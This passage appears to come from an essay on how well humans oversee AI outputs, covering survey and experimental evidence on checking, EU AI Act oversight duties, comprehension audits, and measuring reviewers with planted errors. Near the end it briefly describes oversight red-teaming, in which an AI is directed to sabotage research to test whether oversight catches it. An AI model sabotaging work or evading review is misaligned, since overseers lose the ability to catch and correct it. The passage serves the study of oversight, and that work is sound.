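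In *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria said they cross-checked outputs. The survey counted anyone who named at least one outside source as a checker, however often they used it, so the figure doesn't measure the share of outputs checked. Most checkers used a single source, usually Google. In the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues, almost a third of participants opened no web pages. The two groups differed in many ways, but the contrast shows why self-reports can't replace measurements of how often people check.

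People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they checked (91.5% compared with 80.8%). Oyemike and colleagues suggest that doubts about an AI's reliability lead people to verify its answers. Checking could also lead to the complaints, since people who check are more likely to find wrong answers. The respondents were mostly young, educated people who used AI daily, and they came from social media and professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

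People can also be wrong about whether they have verified something. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, asked 23 people to solve four problems and say whether they believed ChatGPT's answers and could prove them correct. The paper's reported gap of 80.8 percentage points between belief and performance on the hardest problem is unreliable. It is based on a success rate of 13.0%, but another table in the paper gives 11 of 23, or 47.8%. It also compares the beliefs of people who supposedly used ChatGPT with the results of everyone who attempted the problem.

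The wrong answers are more informative than the gap. The problem asked for the most profitable mix of two products, with a limit of 100 units in total. Many people chose 80 units of A and 20 of B, for a profit of 4,600, although 100 units of A would have earned 5,000. That plan breaks none of the rules, so someone who checked it against each one would have found nothing wrong and might sincerely have said she had verified it. To find the error, she had to look for a better plan. As with the doctor's drug list, checking only what was in the answer could miss an important omission.

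Self-reports are good evidence of what people believe, how confident they feel and why they think they do or don't check, but they can't establish how often people check or how many errors they find. To find that out, a researcher could ask people to describe their usual checks and then watch them review outputs with known faults.

### Duties of oversight in law

Some laws require human oversight without specifying how well the overseer must perform. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. As Bodkin and colleagues note, it requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override a system's output, and to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on it too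 much, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

People can be aware of over-reliance and still be unable to avoid it. In the life-support simulator, every student who followed a wrong diagnosis had heard a warning that the aid could fail. Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that, according to the evidence, people can't do what these policies rely on them to do. He also argued that such policies cause harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt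 a faulty algorithm.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), supports Green's concern. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

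Reviewers who see one applicant at a time have difficulty noticing discrimination. Each rejection may look reasonable, since most applicants have some weakness. The unfairness appears only when someone compares applicants who differ in sex or nationality but are otherwise alike. An overseer would need permission and time to make such comparisons, and the power to override a recommendation.

One could object to Green that these failures come from particular arrangements and not from human oversight in general. Students in the simulator followed fewer wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail, and trained wound-care staff agreed with fewer wrong recommendations than their colleagues did. A human overseer may also be useful for other reasons, such as hearing an appeal or switching a system off. These points don't justify a policy that merely requires a person to be present, but they do support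 Green's own proposal that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

Other rules leave the same gap. Bodkin and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks whether an organisation has the right processes but not whether its staff understand the systems. American guidance on how banks should manage model risks is more demanding, but its 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents. Regulators do certify the knowledge of some individuals, such as nuclear plant operators.

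Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The prospect of an audit might make people check more carefully beforehand. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), which the proposal cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

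The audit measures understanding, not the ability to find errors. Ruth could explain every line of the date function and still not think of leap years, while Daniel found the fault without reading the code. A well-chosen test can justify approving code that nobody understands, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. Understanding matters more when a reviewer has to choose which tests to run or fix the faults they reveal.

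### Measuring whether reviewers find errors

To measure whether reviewers find errors, an organisation needs some outputs that it already knows to be correct or incorrect. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each review the same 1,000 functions over several months. Their company has verified that 950 are correct and has planted an error in each of the other 50.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Functions approved | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
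| Planted errors caught | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Correct functions rejected | 45 of 950 (5%) | 10 of 950 (1%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Their approval rates are identical, but Daniel catches eight times as many errors and rejects fewer correct functions. If the company recorded only the errors caught, it would reward a reviewer who rejected everything.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a team catches 24 of 40 planted errors (60%) and finds 30 real errors in the same month. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors and the team missed 20. But with only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 45% to 74%, so the team could plausibly have missed anywhere from 11 to 37. Individual scores are even less certain. A reviewer who caught six out of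 ten would have an interval of about 31% to 83%. Anthropic's experiment used only one dangerous command per tester, so it could measure the group's performance but not rank individual testers.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are mostly misspelt names and missing brackets, the team may catch nearly all of them and still miss every leap-year fault. The company should base the planted errors on ones that have reached customers, and include omissions as well as false statements. People find a larger share of errors when errors are common, so planting many may make the measured rate too high for ordinary work. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers approve before they do harm.

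A second team could instead examine a random sample of approved outputs much more thoroughly. This finds real errors without changing what the first reviewers see. If the second team found six errors in 300 approved outputs, about 2% of approved work would contain an error that the team can recognise. The sample has to be large when errors are rare, and the second team must not rely on the same AI as the first.

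Bodkin and colleagues describe two related proposals by Chan and colleagues. In *oversight red-teaming*, an organisation directs an AI to undermine its research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether the oversight system catches the attempt. In a *retrospective*, the organisation traces known defects to the review that missed them, and records how severe they were and how long they went unnoticed. Red-teaming can test for failures that have never happened, unlike a retrospective, which covers only those that somebody eventually found.

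None of these methods shows why a reviewer missed an error unless the company also records what the reviewer did before approving the work. For example, if Ruth ran no tests, she may need more time, but if she ran twenty tests, all on dates in March, she needs help choosing what to test.
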